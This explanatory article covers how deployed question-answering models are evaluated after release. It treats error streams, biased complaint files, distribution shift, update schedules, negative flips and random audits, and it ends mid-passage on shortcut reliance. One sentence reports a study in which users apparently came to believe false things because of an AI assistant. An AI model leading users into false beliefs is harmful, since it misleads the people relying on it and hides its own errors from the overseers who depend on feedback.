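# Error streams in deployed question-answering models: how they differ from random test sets, and what that means for when to update

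## A question-answering model after release

A question-answering model is a computer program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Most in use today are language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text by adjusting many internal numbers called parameters. Companies use them in help desks, search boxes and voice assistants.

Before release, developers usually judge a question-answering model on a random test set, which consists of questions picked at random from the same collection as the training data and kept out of training. After release, users choose the questions, and what they ask changes from month to month. The model's maintainers rarely have time to check every answer and mostly hear about the wrong ones. They have to use those wrong answers to work out how well the model is doing and whether to change it.

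An imaginary broadband company's support staff answered 50,000 customer questions last year. The company kept each question with the answer that settled it, and in January it uses this record to train a help-desk model. The record is the model's upstream data, meaning the data it trained on before release.

### Three ways of answering

How the model finds its answers determines what can go out of date. In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage along with the question and copies out the stretch of words, or span, that answers it. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used collection of such questions on Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". In an extractive help desk, a person or another program must first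 supply the right help page. If the page is old, the copied answer will be old too.

A closed-book model receives only the question and must answer from its parameters. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares this to an exam for which the student must memorise everything beforehand. The parameters contain nothing about events after the training data ends. *RealTime QA* (2022), a test built on current news, treats the inability to deal with new events or updated information as a basic limit of closed-book models.

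An open-book question-answering system searches a store of documents for passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the question. For one such system, *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) split news articles into six-sentence passages and retrieved 20 of them per question. This design is easy to update because maintainers can add new articles to the store without retraining anything. However, the model that reads the passages keeps its old parameters, and the search may keep returning old pages unless somebody removes or dates them.

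Suppose the broadband company chooses a closed-book model, so that only a change to the model itself can change its answers.

### The random test

Before training, the company shuffles its 50,000 questions and holds back 5,000 as the random test set. Rajpurkar and colleagues shuffled whole articles instead of single questions, so no test question shares an article with a training question. They used 80% of the articles for training, 10% for making choices during development and 10% for the final test.

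Some questions are held back from training because a model that fits its training examples well may just have been lucky, and testing it on fresh questions exposes that. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning*, imagines choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If enough poor archers try, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident and be chosen.

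The test assumes that questions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that each kind of question, with its correct answer, is as likely to appear in later use as in training or the test. Independent means that knowing one question doesn't help predict the next. If the model answers 4,500 of the 5,000 test questions correctly, the company can expect it to answer about 90% correctly next month, provided that next month's customers resemble last year's.

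Shuffling last year's questions before splitting them into training and test sets makes the test set resemble last year's traffic, but doesn't make it resemble next year's. It also puts questions from each week in both sets, so the model trains on questions from the same weeks it is tested on. Real traffic can also violate the assumption that questions are independent, since one damaged cable can lead to four hundred nearly identical questions in an evening.

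### New questions and new answers

The company releases the model in February. The model's query stream is the questions it then receives, in order of arrival. In March the company starts selling a new router, and customers ask how to connect it to their television box. Last year's record contains no such question. In April the company moves its payment date from the 1st of the month to the 15th. Customers still ask "When is my payment due?", but the answer the model learned is now wrong.

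Both events are distribution shifts. The router changed P(x), the probability of each question x arriving, while the payment date changed P(y | x), the probability that y is the correct answer to x. After the router, the model needs new training examples, but everything in last year's record is still true. The payment date made some of the examples in that record wrong, so somebody must find and correct them before the record is used for training again.

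Data-stream researchers call a change in P(x) "virtual drift" and a change in P(y | x) "real drift" (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026). The name "virtual drift" can mislead, because this kind of change can still cause errors. A help-desk model with no training on the new router will probably fail on questions about it, even though no correct answer has changed. Such questions are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. *Survey on Online Streaming Continual Learning* (Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2023) describes virtual drift as leaving the model unaffected, which fits a model that already handles the newly popular inputs.

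The correct answers to many questions can change at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all 696 of its districts. Phan and Nguyen (2026) built a set of test questions from this reform in *ViAdminShift*. One asks which province-level unit contains the area of Bình Dương. The correct answer changed from Bình Dương in June to Ho Chi Minh City in July. Eleven provinces did not change, so similar questions about them kept their old answers.

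Most facts change more slowly or not at all. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. The chemical symbol for gold is unlikely to change, while the US president changes every few years. Sometimes the rate varies. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes often during the Games and not at all between them.

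### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

A stream whose distribution changes over time is non-stationary. A simple formula helps to tell the patterns of change apart. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, write the distribution that a released model meets as a blend of the training distribution p and some other distribution v:

q = (1 − β) · p + β · v

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new material. At β = 0 the distribution has not shifted, and at β = 1 the new material has completely replaced the old distribution.

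In a sudden change, β jumps. The company's new payment date takes effect overnight, and the old answers about it become wrong. In a gradual change, β climbs while old and new exist side by side, as when customers move from copper lines to fibre over a year and the help desk hears from both groups. In a recurring change, β rises and falls again, as with questions about using a phone abroad, which come every summer and fade every autumn. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also distinguishes incremental change, which passes through intermediate forms with no clear line between old and new. Its example is payment fraud that shifts by degrees from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots.

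A help desk seldom meets one change at a time. In July, perhaps 60% of its questions concern last year's topics, 25% the new router, 10% phone use abroad and 5% the payment date. Customers bought the router on different days, the holiday season began while they were still setting it up, and people went on forgetting their passwords throughout. The blend therefore needs more than two ingredients. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a general form, which for the help desk comes to

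P_t = π_(t,1) · D_1 + π_(t,2) · D_2 + … + π_(t,K) · D_K

Here D_k is the distribution of questions of kind k, and π_(t,k) is the share of that kind in period t. The shares add up to 1 and drift from week to week.

Laboratory studies of models that learn over time have often divided the training data into separate tasks. For instance, researchers train a network on handwritten zeros and ones, then on twos and threes, and so on. The switch from one pair to the next is a task boundary. Many methods rely on these boundaries because, as *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2018) explains, they mark good moments to consolidate what the network has learned. The help desk has no such boundaries, because its messages arrive without a label for their kind and the router questions don't end on a particular day.

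### Complaints and the error stream

Some of the model's answers are now wrong. To keep track, the company divides the query stream into episodes. An episode is the batch of consecutive queries between two opportunities to update the model, here one week apart. Q_t is the set of questions from week t paired with their correct answers, f_0 is the model as released, and f_(t−1) is the model in service during week t, after the last opportunity to update. If the company hasn't updated the model, f_(t−1) is still f_0.

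The error stream is the part of the query stream that the model in service at the time answered wrongly. In the notation of Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, the errors of week t are

E_t = {(x, y) in Q_t : f_(t−1)(x) ≠ y}

that is, all pairs of a question x and correct answer y in that week's queries for which the model in service does not return y. The sign ≠ hides some work. A literal comparison would count "April 15th" as wrong where the record has "April 15", an example that Roberts and colleagues give, so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

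E_t depends on the model as well as on the users. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions in week 9, 100 of them about the router. If the released model gets 80 of the router questions and 40 of the others wrong, E_9 holds 120 pairs, two thirds of them about the router. If the company had already taught the model about the router, it might have failed on only 10 of those questions and the same 40 others. E_9 would then hold 50 pairs, a fifth of them about the router, even though the customers had asked the same questions. Every update therefore changes what enters the error stream later, while a random test set keeps the same 5,000 questions whichever model is tested.

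Nor does the company see all of E_9. Perhaps 30 of the 120 customers notice that the answer is wrong and write in. Those 30 are the reported errors, and they need not resemble the other 90. (The literature is not uniform here. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, uses "error stream" for the running record of prediction errors that a retraining rule watches, which includes the zeros for correct answers.)

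### Scoring a model that changes

If the company trains the model on the complaints of week 9 and then tests it on the same complaints, the score will be too high. Prequential evaluation, which Gunasekara and colleagues also call test-then-train, avoids this by scoring the model's answer to each query before the query can be used for training. A running average over the whole stream is slow to reflect a recent decline, so maintainers can restrict the score to a sliding window of recent queries or give older ones less weight.

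Scoring an answer also requires knowing the correct one, which may come late. A customer might follow the model's instructions on Monday, find on Friday that the connection still drops, and learn the right instructions from a technician the following week. The time between the model's answer and learning the correct one is called the label delay. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of patients recovering from surgery, whose data arrive steadily although doctors need weeks of checks to tell a recovery from a complication. They model the delay as d steps, so the labels that arrive at step t belong to the cases from step t − d.

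For the help desk, let d be two weeks. In week 10, the company knows the right answers only up to week 8. If training and checking a new model takes another week, the old model stays in service until week 11, and its replacement has not been trained on data from weeks 9 and 10.

### The update

The quickest update would be to train the existing model a little further on only the reported errors. The model may then answer the router questions correctly but fail on password resets, which it used to get right. Losing abilities through an update is called forgetting. A question that the model answered correctly before the update but wrongly after it is called a negative flip.

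Neural networks forget because they use the same parameters to answer many questions. Training on router questions adjusts those parameters to improve the router answers, which is likely to move them away from the values that suited the password questions. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network can often learn both kinds of material when the examples are mixed together, so limited capacity is not the explanation. Replay applies this by mixing stored older examples into the new training data. However, a model that is strongly protected against forgetting tends to learn new answers more slowly. Forgetting is awkward for the company when topics recur, because an update in winter can damage the answers about phone use abroad, a topic few customers will ask about until summer.

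A model's update schedule is the rule that decides when to change it. A calendar schedule retrains the model on fixed dates, such as the first Monday of each month, regardless of its recent performance. A triggered schedule updates the model after a sign of trouble, which in Dasari's study is either a recent error rate above a set threshold or a statistical test that detects a change in that rate. These triggers cannot fire until someone has established which answers were wrong, so label delay also delays them. A continuous schedule adjusts the model slightly after every labelled example.

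Each retraining takes money and staff time, but an outdated model makes mistakes every week it stays in use. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the choice of retraining dates as a balance between the two. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that deployment procedures, validation requirements and internal oversight make continuous updating impractical for many organisations, so they collect data and update in batches. For the broadband company, updating in batches at least leaves time to test the new model on last year's password questions before releasing it to customers.

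## What a random test set and an error stream can each measure

By spring the broadband company has two records of its model's performance: a score on 5,000 random test questions and a growing file of customer complaints. The score's mathematical guarantee applies to last year's customers. The complaints come from this year's customers but aren't a random sample, so the company can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing how they reached the file.

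### The guarantee behind a random sample

Let R_p(f) be the probability that a fixed model f answers wrongly when a question comes from the distribution p. The company scores each of its n test questions as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then takes the average:

R̂ = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) / n

Every test question is drawn from p, so each score ℓ_i has expected value R_p(f). Their average is therefore an unbiased estimate of R_p(f). One test may come out too high or too low, but the deviations would average out over many repetitions.

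Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a single test is likely to stray. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) gives it for independent observations between 0 and 1, which for the help desk means

P(|R̂ − R_p(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

With n = 5,000, the right-hand side falls to 5% at ε = 0.019. The company's model got 10% of the test questions wrong, so the 95% interval for its true error rate on questions like last year's runs from 8.1% to 11.9%. This interval is conservative because the inequality holds whatever the true rate is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the binomial standard error √(R̂(1 − R̂)/n), which is 0.42 percentage points here. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a narrower, approximate interval of 9.2% to 10.8%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

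Both intervals assume that nobody used the test questions to build the model. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the Hoeffding guarantee does not automatically hold when the same sample is used for training and testing. A bound for that case has to cover every model training might have produced. For a linear classifier with ten inputs, which is far simpler than any language model, the paper's bound adds 38 percentage points to the error measured on 5,000 examples. The corresponding one-sided Hoeffding margin for a model fixed in advance is 1.7 points.

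### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose the company has since improved its model, which now gets 5% of familiar questions wrong. Of the 1,000 questions the model receives in one week, 900 are familiar and 100 are about the new router. It gets 60% of the router questions wrong.

The interval still covers R_p(f), but the company now needs the error rate on this week's distribution q. If q is a blend with weight β on the new material v, as in the formula from Dadalto and colleagues, the error rates blend in the same way:

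R_q(f) = (1 − β) · R_p(f) + β · R_v(f)

The test set measures R_p(f), which is 5%, but not β or R_v(f). This week β is 0.1 and R_v(f) is 60%, so the model gets 10.5% of questions wrong, about twice the test-set error rate. A test set four times as large would only narrow the interval around 5%.

Changed answers also make the test set's answer key wrong. A model that has learned the new payment date will lose marks for it until the company corrects the key.

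### What fills the error stream

If n queries arrive and a share π_k of them are of kind k, then n · π_k queries are of that kind. The model gets a fraction e_k of them wrong, which makes n · π_k · e_k errors. Dividing by the total number of errors gives the share of kind k in the error stream:

s_k = π_k · e_k / (π_1 · e_1 + π_2 · e_2 + … + π_K · e_K)

A topic can therefore appear often in the error stream because customers ask about it often or because the model often answers those questions incorrectly. In the example week, the 900 familiar questions produce 45 errors and the 100 router questions produce 60. Router questions make up 10% of the traffic but 57% of the 105 errors.

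Every update changes this mix, so a topic's share of the errors can rise even if the model handles that topic no worse than before. For example, if an update halved only the familiar errors, the router's share would rise from 57% to 73%.

If the company knew about every error, it could still calculate the overall error rate by dividing the number of errors by the number of queries. Lin and colleagues do this in their simulations with a "cumulative success rate", which is one minus the ratio of errors to queries so far. For this week, that rate is 89.5%. The calculation is inaccurate when some errors go undiscovered.

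### What fills the complaints file

Let r_k be the fraction of errors of kind k that customers report. Kind k's share of the reports is then proportional to π_k · e_k · r_k. Suppose customers report 20% of the familiar errors, because they can check a bill against their bank statement, but only 5% of the router errors, because they blame the router or themselves. The company then receives 9 reports about familiar topics and 3 about the router.

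| | Queries | Errors | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 45 | 9 |
| Router | 100 | 60 | 3 |
| Router's share | 10% | 57% | 25% |

Staff who rely on the reports will work on familiar topics, although the router causes most of the errors. If they assume the 12 reports include every error, they will conclude that the model answers 98.8% of questions correctly.

Reporting rates in real services are low. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every reply. Users pressed one of them on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, covering 2% of conversations. Low rates do more harm if they differ between kinds of error, and there is reason to think they do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up ratings in conversations where users had apparently come to believe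 something false because of an AI assistant. This is consistent with the fact that people can't complain about a mistake they believe, though the category excludes plain task failures such as wrong calculations, which a help desk would also count as errors.

Unhappy customers may also leave without complaining. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), on Samsung's support chat, raises the possibility that the most dissatisfied customers quit before reaching the survey. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates the effect of such departures over time. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 12 of the other 40 leave, a survey of the remaining 88 will find 68% satisfied.

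The number of reports measures only the product of the three factors. If router reports double from 3 to 6, customers may be asking twice as many router questions, the model may be answering twice the proportion incorrectly, or more customers may recognise the wrong answer after reading a forum post. Any of these changes could therefore trigger an update rule based on complaints.

### Judging an update on the old errors

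The company updates the model and tests it on the same 1,000 questions. The new version fixes 30 of the router errors but gives wrong answers to 27 familiar questions that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 868 | 27 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 75 |

The update fixes 29% of the 105 old errors, a figure Lin and colleagues call the error-fixing rate. Across all 1,000 questions, however, errors fall only from 105 to 102, because errors on familiar topics rise from 45 to 72.

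The old error set contains only questions from the bottom row of the table, which the old version got wrong. The old version therefore scores zero on it, and no replacement can score lower. The 27 negative flips are in the top row, so the error set excludes them. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of questions, which is 2.7% here. Measuring it requires a sample that includes questions the old version answered correctly. *MUSCLE* (2024), which compared successive versions of models such as Llama and Phi, found more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains, which are also the updates whose value is most in doubt.

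A retrained model can correct some of its predecessor's errors without learning anything new. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to write questions about a passage until an extractive question-answering model failed. They kept only the failures, so the model's exact-match score was 0.0. They then retrained the same type of model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Averaged over ten runs, the retrained models scored between 10.7% and 19.7% on the development questions, depending on the type of model. Some of a model's errors are therefore specific to that copy, and almost any retraining will fix some of them while creating others elsewhere.

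Old errors are also a poor basis for choosing between candidate models. Bartolo and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on all their data combined. BERT scored higher on questions written to make RoBERTa fail (43.0% to 41.6%), and RoBERTa scored higher on questions written to make BERT fail (55.1% to 52.1%). *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) similarly found that using one model to filter out easy test questions can leave a set that is unfairly hard for models built on the same foundation. With the strongest filtering model, scores on two language-inference tests bunched between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change the ranking.

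The company can use both rows of the table to test whether the update helped. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 test for comparing two versions of a model. The test uses only the 57 flips, because questions on which the versions agree don't show which is better. If the versions were equally accurate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. Fifty-seven tosses of a fair coin produce 30 or more heads about 40% of the time, so a split of 30 to 27 is no evidence of improvement. If the versions kept disagreeing at this rate, the company would need about 24,000 questions for a 95% interval around a gain of 0.3 points to exclude zero.

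### Apparent gains from running the model again

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats each reply as one draw from a distribution of possible replies. A model with no recorded failure on a question may still have a substantial chance of getting it wrong next time.

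Suppose the 105 errors arose as follows. The model always gets 75 of the questions wrong, and there are 60 more on which it is right half the time, of which 30 happened to go wrong. The company runs the unchanged model again. About 15 of the 30 unlucky questions now come out right, so the model appears to have repaired 14% of its errors. Meanwhile about 15 of the 30 lucky ones come out wrong, and the total is still 105. In general, if question i fails with probability p_i, a rerun will repair an expected share of about

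Σ p_i · (1 − p_i) / Σ p_i

of the errors from the first run. The share is zero only if every question that can fail always fails. Half of the 29% repair rate in the earlier example could come from this alone.

Turning off the random choice of words doesn't fully solve the problem. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can answer differently depending on the hardware or on which other requests it processes at the same time. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by testing an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem and random word choice turned off. The model appeared to have learned to solve 6 problems and lost the ability to solve 9. When they instead drew 128 answers per problem and compared success rates, it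 appeared to have learned none and lost one.

Hard problems are especially misleading. Xu and colleagues identified 25 contest problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. In another 128 attempts, the same model answered 7 of them correctly at least once. Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven, but across 110 pairs of runs of the unchanged model, the stricter rule still produced a false gain rate of 5.8%. Maintainers should therefore rerun the old model more than once as a control to estimate how much of a repair rate is noise.

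Some losses remain after such controls. After further training, Qwen3-8B failed between 88 and 106 problems that it had solved before, out of 1,163, compared with 8 for the unchanged model. Xu and colleagues chose problems near the limit of the model's ability, so the rate for everyday questions may well be lower.

### The cost of questions that arrive together

The error formulas above treat each question as separate evidence, but a damaged cable can make many questions from the same week succeed or fail together. If an episode contains m questions and any two have correlation ρ in whether the model gets them wrong, the variance of the episode's average error is larger than for independent questions by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing by that factor gives the effective sample size:

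n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With 100 episodes of 64 questions, the episode size in the streams of Lin and colleagues, and a correlation of 0.1, the 6,400 questions are worth 6,400 / 7.3, or about 877, independent ones. The standard error is 2.7 times as large as it would be if all 6,400 were independent. The company needs more weeks, because collecting more questions in each episode hardly helps. Even with unlimited questions, each episode would be worth at most 1/ρ = 10 independent ones, so 100 episodes would be worth at most 1,000. The formula also assumes that the weeks are independent of one another, which a two-week outage would violate.

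Ordinary test sets have the same problem when several questions share a passage. When Miller recalculated the standard errors for the reading test DROP to account for shared passages, they tripled. By the same arithmetic, DROP's 9,622 questions on 588 passages give about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. The increase was only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so the effect has to be measured for each test set.

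The correlation matters when the company uses some weeks to predict others. If it only wants the error rate for one past week, it can draw a random sample from that week's log, and the usual confidence interval will be valid no matter how similar the questions are.

### Reweighting the old test set

When the mix of questions has changed but the correct answers have not, the company may be able to correct its old test score. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, following a paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes his remedy, which is to weight each old example by w(x) = q(x) / p(x), its probability now divided by its probability then. This works because

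Σ q(x) · e(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · e(x)

where e(x) is the chance of a wrong answer to question x. The left side is the new error rate, and the right side is an average that the old test set can estimate.

Suppose 250 of the 5,000 test questions concern phone use abroad. The model gets 24% of those wrong and 4% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 5%. In July the topic grows from 5% of traffic to 15%. The company can estimate the new error rate without labelling any new questions by counting each of the 250 questions three times and each of the others about 0.89 times. The estimate rises to 7%.

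The same method doesn't help with the router, because last year's record contains no router questions to weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) formally states the requirement that any input that can occur now must have been possible in the old data. Weighting also can't fix the payment date, since it would only change how much an answer that is now wrong counts.

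Large weights also make the estimate less stable. If a topic with ten test questions grows from 0.2% of traffic to 20%, each of those questions gets a weight of 100, and together they determine a fifth of the estimate. The whole test set then gives an estimate only about as precise as one from 240 equally weighted questions. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that weighting can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance. Shimodaira also proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. The company must estimate the weights too, and *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyses how errors in estimated weights affect the accuracy of a model trained with them.

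The company could also try weighting the complaints file. Bianca Zadrozny's 2004 paper on sample selection bias, as *Stratified Learning* summarises it, weights each example by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample. With the true reporting rates, this gives the correct total on average: 9 / 0.20 + 3 / 0.05 = 45 + 60 = 105 errors. But the company doesn't know the rates. If it guesses 10% for the router instead of 5%, it will estimate 75 errors. Even with the right rate, each router report counts as 20 errors, and chance alone would often produce one or five reports instead of three. Weighting also can't reveal negative flips, because correct answers have no chance of entering the file and so can't be recovered by any weight.

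### Choosing what to check

The company can set the selection probabilities itself instead of guessing them. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that when an algorithm makes a biased selection with known probabilities, those probabilities determine exactly how to correct the bias.

Suppose a simple program flags 200 of the week's 1,000 questions as risky. Staff check 80 of those, chosen at random, and 80 of the other 800. They find 26 errors in the risky group and 4 in the rest. The raw error rate, 30 out of 160, is nearly 19%, which is far too high because staff checked a larger share of the questions likely to have errors. Dividing each group's errors by its sampling rate gives an estimated 26 / 0.4 + 4 / 0.1 = 105 errors, or 10.5% of the week's questions.

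Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed this idea for machine learning. Their method picks M questions one at a time from a pool of N. A second model, the surrogate, estimates where the tested model is likely to be wrong, and those questions get a higher probability of selection. The m-th pick, which had probability q of selection at that point, receives the weight

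v_m = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) · (1 / ((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

If all remaining questions are equally likely to be picked, q is 1 / (N − m + 1), the weight is 1, and the result is the plain average. Otherwise, the weights remove the bias exactly.

The ideal rule selects questions with probability proportional to their true loss. With right-or-wrong scoring, that means selecting only errors. A single pick would then give the exact error rate, but only because calculating the probability of selecting that question requires already knowing the number of errors. An error stream, such as a complaints file, also contains only errors, but it can't be used to measure the error rate without their selection probabilities.

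Practical versions fall short of the ideal but save labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reports estimation errors 25% to 50% lower than with random selection in typical cases, on text-classification tasks. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. The method failed on one dataset, which had many wrong labels. A question the model seems likely to get right has a small chance of selection and so a large weight if selected, so one wrong label there can distort the estimate.

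*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) supplements verified answers with unverified guesses. For the help desk, a stronger model could guess the answers to all 1,000 questions while staff verify a sample. The guesses give a rough error count for the whole week and for the sample, and the difference shows whether the sample was unusually hard or easy. The method uses this difference to correct its estimate, which stays unbiased even if the guesses are poor, provided the strength of the correction is fixed in advance. The correction reduces the variance when the guesses are good but can increase it when they are bad. The method also selects some questions uniformly at random, so that every question has a chance of being picked. The paper tests it only on tabular data and images, so how much checking it would save in question answering is still unknown.

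### A random audit beside the complaints

The simplest remedy is for staff to check a random sample of all queries every week, whether or not anyone complained. From the 1,000 questions in the example, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 on the router, 12 of them wrong, and 180 familiar ones, 9 of them wrong. The estimated error rate would be 10.5%, give or take 4 points. This estimate is rough, but the sample would be enough to show that the test set's 5% is out of date and that questions about the router account for the increase.

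Staff can also use an audit to estimate the reporting rates by checking which of the errors they found had led to a complaint. One week is too short for this because only two or three of the 21 errors would have a matching complaint. The company would have to combine several months of audits.

The company can then use the audited questions to compare an old version with a new one, since the old version got most of them right. Two hundred questions are enough to expose a disastrous update. At that pace, a difference as small as 105 errors against 102 would take years to detect, and the company may reasonably decide that it doesn't need to detect it.

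An audit is weakest on rare topics. If five customers in a week ask about an emergency line for a medical alarm, a sample of 200 questions will miss all five about a third of the time, but one angry phone call would reveal the problem. Staff should then fix the answer, but they should not add the question to the audit sample, because the sample's error rate is reliable only if its questions are chosen at random.

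## Test sets from other sources and later dates

Before release, a company has no traffic to audit, but it can run the finished model on a second test set, from another source or a later date, and measure how much its score changes. Researchers have done this with hundreds of question-answering models. Scores usually fall, by an amount that depends heavily on where the new questions come from.

### Four new test sets for SQuAD

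In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a collection of questions on Wikipedia articles. They followed the original procedure closely, using passages of similar length and giving the crowdworkers who wrote the questions the same instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. The main difference was the source of the passages. One set used more Wikipedia articles, and the other three used New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each set has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

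They then tested more than 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when an answer shares words with a reference answer.

The new Wikipedia set was a check on overfitting. Researchers had competed on the same test set for almost four years and might have ended up with models that suited those particular questions. If S is the old test set, D the distribution behind it, and S′ and D′ their new counterparts, the difference in a model's average loss L has three parts:

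L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first part is the effect of reusing the old test set, the second is the effect of the new distribution, and the third is chance in drawing the new questions. Chance amounted to about 0.6 F1 points either way on the new Wikipedia set. Scores on the old set and this new one rose together along a nearly straight line, with an average difference of 1.5 points. If reuse had done much harm, the newest models would have gained on the old set but not on the new one. The best models lost slightly more than the weakest, but the line didn't flatten at the top. Miller and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting.

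The other sources had larger effects:

| Source of passages | Average drop, all models | Drop, BERT-Large | Drop, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

The humans were the researchers, who practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. Their scores dropped almost as much on the new Wikipedia articles as on the Amazon reviews, so the change of source had almost no effect on them. That makes it unlikely that the models' losses came from badly written or unanswerable questions. BERT-Large fell 7.3 points short of a perfect score on SQuAD and 19.2 points short on the Amazon reviews.

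A change in the mix of answer types explains only a small fraction of the drop. Miller and colleagues tested this by working out each model's score for each type of answer, such as people or numbers, and reweighting those scores to match the new mix. Grouping questions by sentence structure explained little more, and grouping them by the kind of reasoning required explained almost nothing. The company will probably have the same problem if it reweights its old test set by topic, because reweighting allows for more billing questions but assumes that the new ones are as easy as the old ones.

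### How far one score predicts another

The models ranked in mostly the same order on the new test sets as on SQuAD. A model that scored one point higher than another on SQuAD scored about 1.0 points higher on the New York Times set, 1.2 on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon. One exception was XLNet, which came first on SQuAD and fifth on Amazon.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended the comparison to over 350 models and 16 datasets, including trivia, medical articles, film plots and English exams. SQuAD supplied the training data, and the other 15 datasets were out-of-distribution. To compare models of unequal ability, they drew a trend line through the fully trained models and measured how far each model lay above it:

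effective robustness = score on the new data − score the trend predicts from SQuAD

Most models lay close to the line. Architecture made no difference, and neither did two training methods designed to improve robustness. Size had little effect among models with similar SQuAD scores. For these models, a better score on the random test set usually meant a better score on the other test sets.

The main exceptions were models with little or no training on SQuAD. Some received only the passage and question, while others also saw a few worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning). Both groups did better on the new datasets than their SQuAD scores predicted. The best fully trained model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but they scored about the same on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD training examples for GPT models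 from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell.

The broadband company could run into this when choosing between a model trained on its own records and a general model with a few examples in the prompt. The trained model may score much higher on last year's questions and still have no advantage on questions about the router.

An average over many datasets can also hide differences between them. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. More pretraining didn't improve average robustness in extractive question answering, but it did help on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. A company with medical customers would care more about that result than about the average.

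Even a test set from a different source can miss a weakness. Some models find answers through shortcuts, such as picking a phrase close to words that also appear in the question. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, measured a model's reliance on a shortcut by splitting SQuAD questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, then comparing the model's accuracy on each. They ranked popular models by this reliance and by their scores on several datasets, and compared the rankings using Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

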